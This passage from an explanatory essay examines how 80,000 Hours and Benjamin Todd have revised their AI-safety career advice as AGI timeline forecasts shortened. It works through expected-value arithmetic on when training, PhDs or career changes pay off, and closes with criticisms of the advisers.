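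80,000 Hours also thought the decision to do a PhD didn't depend much on timelines. It considered transformative AI plausible by the end of the 2030s, and a PhD took four to six years. But like Lawsen, whose post on PhDs the guide recommends, it thought personal fit mattered more than delay. It added that students can drop out fairly easily if they learn that AI is closer than expected. *New career review*, a forum copy from when the guide was new, has the same passage, which was still on the 80,000 Hours website in August 2026.

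Forecasts have shortened considerably since then. In 2023, for someone whose median was the end of the 2030s, about 16 years away, a five-year delay was worthwhile if it raised later output by 24%. In January 2027, Greenblatt's median for the full automation of AI research was about four years away, and on that forecast the same delay is worthwhile only if it more than doubles later output. A PhD that suits someone very well could still raise their output that much, but far fewer PhDs will meet this threshold than the earlier one.

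### Policy moves to the top in 2024

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* ranked AI governance and policy above technical safety research, reversing their previous order. Governments had become more willing to act, and the number of governance jobs was growing especially fast. Governance was also a less developed field than technical research, and AI companies were lobbying against rules meant to reduce risk. 80,000 Hours knew of many people with strong technical records who had moved into governance because they thought they could achieve more there.

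It also argued that technical success wouldn't be enough. Even if researchers found a way to align AI, governments might have to make sure every company used it. Policy could also slow development to give researchers more time, and address dangers that alignment research doesn't, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

80,000 Hours still expected technical research to be the best option for many people. The ranking contains no numbers, so an entrant can't tell how much worse their chances in policy must be for technical work to be the better choice. Suppose a year of policy work is worth 1.2 years of technical work, but someone has a 30% chance of a policy post and a 40% chance of a technical one. Technical work then has the higher expected value, at 0.40 compared with 0.36 (0.30 × 1.2) for policy.

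The same update revised the advice on working at leading AI companies. 80,000 Hours surveyed experts and found that they disagreed widely, even when they held similar views of the risks. It thought safety research, security and some governance roles were much more likely to help than roles that clearly speed up AI. It also saw a real danger that most roles at these companies bring powerful AI closer before adequate safeguards exist.

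This complicates the earlier advice to learn engineering there. With a median of five years until advanced AI, two years of learning at such a company must raise later output by 32% to be worthwhile if the work does neither good nor harm. If each of those years does half as much harm as a year of direct safety work does good, the required gain rises to 48%.

### The 2025 shift to AGI

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus its active effort on helping people prepare for AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also covered many other problems. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms around AI, so people could still influence them, and 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people do so.

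80,000 Hours planned to keep its existing articles on other causes online but publish hardly any new ones. Its job board would still list jobs outside AI, though fewer would qualify. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go well, so they could still publish an article on engineered pandemics if AI made such pandemics more likely.

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also told individuals to check whether their plans matched their own timelines. It asked even people working on other causes to consider projects that would produce results sooner. In its guide to technical research, it had told readers to worry less about delay and think about which long-term path suited them. Both pieces of advice are now on its website, and someone choosing a PhD could reasonably cite either in support.

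### Todd's advice by career stage

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out the new career advice in a primer, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. He thought the chance of AGI setting off an explosion in technology before 2030 was high enough to act on. Each year, companies were using about four times as much computing power to train AI, and better methods were making that computing power about three times as efficient. But both trends required a growing share of the economy and of the research workforce. Todd expected them to hit limits between about 2028 and 2032, so either AGI would arrive within roughly five years or progress would slow considerably. If he is right, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is high until the early 2030s and falls afterwards.

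| Starting point | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some work experience, roughly age 25 and over | Spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs | Ask people in the field how best to use the next 3 to 12 months |
| Start of a career, or in need of new skills | Apply for entry-level jobs and fellowships, especially in technical work | Spend 1 to 3 years building a useful skill |
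| Unable to change jobs now | Donate, help others understand the issue or prepare to move later | Keep looking for openings |

The advice in the first row involves little delay. Even 200 hours is five weeks of full-time work, which reduces expected output by about 1% with a median of seven years and about 2% with a median of three. An experienced person can therefore follow this advice without settling on a forecast.

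Todd expects most beginners to need 1 to 3 years of preparation, which is a much larger commitment. With a median of five years, three years of preparation would have to raise later output by 52% to make up for the lost time. With a median of three years, they would have to double it. If each year of preparation made the person 30% more productive than the year before, the total gain after three years would be about 120%, enough in both cases. Todd suggests skills such as policy, machine learning engineering, security, communications and building organisations, partly because they would also help someone find work outside AI safety.

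All else equal, Todd thinks people under 24 should concentrate on career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they have. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. Age is only a rough guide to how quickly someone is still improving, which Todd partly acknowledges by saying the choice depends heavily on a person's opportunities. A 35-year-old changing fields may gain much more from another year of preparation than a 22-year-old who already writes excellent research code.

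Todd thought AGI might arrive in three to five years, and expected unusually good opportunities to continue for another one to ten years after that, while AI improved itself and spread through society. This gives a planning window of 4 to 15 years. He expected the most important decisions to come when companies first deployed systems powerful enough to settle parts of the future permanently, and advised people to prepare for that moment. An entrant who counts only the years until AI research is automated will get a shorter window, because Todd's includes work done afterwards.

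### Is a year of training worth a 30% gain?

For that window, Todd of 80,000 Hours also thinks it is probably worth spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential than one would otherwise have been. The calculations below assume that someone produces nothing during that year and then the same amount in every later year.

```
fixed horizon of T years:      1.3 × (T − 1) > T       if T is above 4.3
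constant hazard, median M:     1.3 × 2^(−1/M) > 1      if M is above 2.6 years
```

At the short end of Todd's window, three years of work at the higher level are worth 3.9 ordinary years, just under the four that the person could have worked without training. At the long end, the work done after training is worth 18.2 ordinary years, compared with 15 without training. The rule therefore holds for nearly the whole window.

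But Todd's evidence runs only to the end of 2024. If his three to five years began in early 2025, they would end between 2028 and 2030. Someone starting in January 2027 and using the same dates would have a window of 2 to 13 years. With a two-year window, someone who trains first would get 1.3 productive years, compared with 2 without training, a much larger loss than in the original window.

A full forecast gives a more reliable answer than either end of a window. Under the version of Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast used earlier, a year of training in 2027 has to raise later output by at least 12% to be worthwhile if the benefit lasts until 2060, or 21% if it ends after 2036. Todd's figure of 30% is enough in both cases. If the hazard rate is instead 30% a year from 2028 to 2031, as an entrant might conclude from the November 2026 forecasts, the requirements rise to 24% and 39%, so a 30%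 gain is enough in the first case but not the second.

The rule is more sensitive to how much the training year matters. In Levin's example, early work has three times the leverage of later work, but Todd expects people to have far more leverage later, when each can direct hundreds of AI workers.

| Value of work in the training year, compared with a later year | Fixed horizon needed | Median needed with a constant hazard rate |
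|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| The same | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Twice | 7.7 years | 5.0 years |
| Three times | 11 years | 7.3 years |

Someone whose median is five years should turn down a 30% gain under Levin's ratio, but should easily accept it under Todd's expectation of growing leverage. If every year has equal value, the first row also describes a student who does half as much useful work during the year as they would have in a job.

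Todd's standard is harder to meet than it sounds because he compares the year of training with "whatever else you would have done", and people also learn in a first job. If a year at work would make someone 20% more productive, a course has to make them 56% more productive than they are today to put them 30% ahead of where the job would have.

The rule doesn't set a limit on years of training, because with a constant hazard rate, any later year that adds another 30% is as worthwhile as the first. In practice, each further year usually adds less. With a median of five years, another year of training stops being worthwhile when it would add less than about 15%.

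### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours explained its strategy by saying that AGI was plausible by 2030. The current version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* says "within the next decade" instead. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely. It gives neither period more than half of the probability.

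The footnote doesn't give enough information to fill in a survival table. It is consistent with a 10% chance of AGI before 2030, 30% in the following five years and 60% later, but also with chances of 45%, 48% and 7% for the same periods.

The revision matters most to people considering long training. If it moved someone's median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI from three years away to seven, three years of skill building would have to raise their later output by 35%, instead of 100%, to be worthwhile. The revision would make almost no difference to whether 200 hours of reading is worthwhile.

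Other pages on the site still give different dates. The guide to technical research gives the end of the 2030s. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says that AI able to do the most economically valuable mental work is likely by 2040 and might come much sooner. It chose a cautious date so that the document would stay accurate for longer, and warned readers not to treat that date as its current forecast. Rodriguez told podcast listeners that 2027 might be their last year to make a difference. Before using any of these dates in a plan, an entrant would need to check when 80,000 Hours wrote the page and what event the date refers to.

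### Todd's three scenarios

Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd on May 7, 2026, the month Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out, and 80,000 Hours published the interview in full. The book gives one set of recommendations to cover the different possible dates for advanced AI. In the interview, Todd separated those dates into three scenarios, and his advice for each depends on how much a person could still improve.

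| Scenario | Student or recent graduate | Established professional |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, with AGI between about 2028 and 2030 | May not have graduated in time to do much | Use existing skills and contacts now |
| Shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s | Build career capital for a few years, since this is where most young people can help more | Work on the first scenario and change plans if AI comes later |
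| Current methods stop improving and progress stalls, perhaps for decades | Try several options and build career capital | More time to retrain or change direction |

Todd had been shocked that February to hear people with some of the best forecasting records give a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. He said he didn't know when it would happen. He thought most people should feel some urgency but shouldn't plan as if only the next three years mattered.

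He gave no probabilities for the scenarios, but an entrant can work out how likely the first must be for a year of training not to be worthwhile. Suppose AGI ends a person's useful work after 3 years in the first scenario, 8 in the second and 30 in the third. A year of training that raises output by 30% then loses 0.4 productive years in the first scenario, but gains 1.1 in the second and 7.7 in the third. The table shows the probability of the first scenario above which starting work immediately is better.

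| | Work in the first scenario worth the same | Work in the first scenario worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third scenarios equally likely | 92% | 79% |
| Third scenario ruled out | 73% | 48% |

On almost any forecast, someone who thinks a long plateau is possible should spend the year training. Skipping the training is better for someone who rules out a long plateau, gives the first scenario about even odds, and thinks work in that scenario matters three times as much.

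Todd used government careers to illustrate the case for waiting. Someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential post might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. But if the median time left is five years, there is only a 25% chance of having those ten years, so a tenfold increase is worth 2.5 times the graduate's present influence on average. If influence has three times as much leverage now as it would later, the graduate does better to use it now. With a hundredfold increase, working toward the senior post is far better. Todd offered both figures as rough guesses, so this comparison isn't enough to decide what a particular graduate should do.

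He concluded that people should aim for a date a little later than the short scenario, where their rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. This isn't quite right mathematically, because where two curves cross depends on their units. Ability multiplied by leverage is highest when ability stops growing fast enough to offset the fall in leverage. If leverage falls by 20% a year, ability has to grow by 25% a year to keep pace. In that case, an entrant who improves by 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% in successive years should aim for the end of the third year, while a senior official who improves by 5% a year should act now.

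Todd says people who want to move quickly often learn the basics from a reading list and a course, choose a broad type of work, talk to people in the field, and then apply for as many jobs and fellowships as they can. Those who get no offers can spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or on another cause.

He also warned that AI could take over a job suddenly. If AI did 0.5% of the work in the first year and its share grew eightfold each year, it would do 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and nearly all of it in the fourth. Someone who began three years of training in the first year would finish just as AI took over the rest. Todd therefore recommended skills that AI will find hard to automate completely and that become more useful as AI improves, such as checking code that AI has written. His arithmetic depends on AI's share of real work growing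 about as fast as the length of the tasks it can complete. Naam's evidence from inside AI companies gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### Other advisers

Todd told Qureshi that newcomers are most often advised to take a course run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation. 80,000 Hours treats such a course as background for choosing a type of work. It is part of the 20 to 200 hours of preparation, so it makes sense even for people who expect advanced AI very soon.

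80,000 Hours also recommends Successif and Halcyon, which specialise in helping mid-career people change field. Specialist help is most useful to people who would give up a good salary to look for a new job. Probably Good advises people working on other causes, and 80,000 Hours mentioned it as an alternative when narrowing its own work. Someone who tries an alignment project and finds it doesn't suit them may get more from an adviser who isn't focused on AI.

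Some advice from individual researchers is less favourable to doctorates. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends undergraduate and master's degrees as better uses of time than a PhD. It adds that starting a PhD without finishing it can be worthwhile, and that students should accept an offer to do real research at an AI lab. 80,000 Hours agrees that engineers often have better options than a PhD. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, written by a former student, questions the degree for researchers as well.

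### Criticisms and replies

When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, a reader named Rocky objected that the effective altruism community would lose a trusted source of advice on many causes, built up over thirteen years. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep that service and launch the AGI work under another name. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed its nuclear and pandemic experts to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

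A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but said that it had limited staff time and that its existing site didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was. The staff member accepted that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its usual audience, agreed that nuclear and pandemic work remained important, and said the general career guide and older articles would stay online.

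Rocky's argument about experts fits Todd's own advice that people over 30 should use the skills they have, since a nuclear specialist already works at full output and would lose some of it by retraining. The narrower focus probably gives people committed to alignment more up-to-date advice. People still deciding between causes lose the most, because the articles on the alternatives will gradually go out of date.

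Another criticism concerns 80,000 Hours' decision to open its YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a video about a single forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours explained that it wanted a compelling story for viewers who didn't yet know or trust it, and thought that a general video about existential risk might need more trust to succeed. A reader had the opposite intuition, arguing that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than a general model presented with its assumptions and the alternatives.

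The reader's worry is reasonable for career decisions. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but someone who watches only the video may remember just the year in the title. Todd's three scenarios, which the video leaves out, are a better basis for a plan. The video also doesn't show that 80,000 Hours has been willing to revise its own dates in public.

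Advisers also say little about how often their advice works. MacKinlay, who modelled the gamble of changing career, complained that they rarely give people the data to estimate their own chances. Todd told Qureshi that many of these jobs are very competitive, but neither his primer nor his interview gives the share of people who succeed among those who try. That share can't be worked out from successful examples alone. Twenty people finding posts after following his steps would mean a 50% success rate if 40 had tried, but 5% if 400 had.

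80,000 Hours says it evaluates its impact centrally and has a record of helping people into valuable work. It also assumes that a few people in the most important fields achieve far more than the rest. Under MacKinlay's model, that assumption could justify many failed attempts, but each person still needs to know the odds before giving up a salary or a place on a course. An entrant who gets a session with an adviser could ask how many people with a similar background looked for a post in the past year and how many found one.
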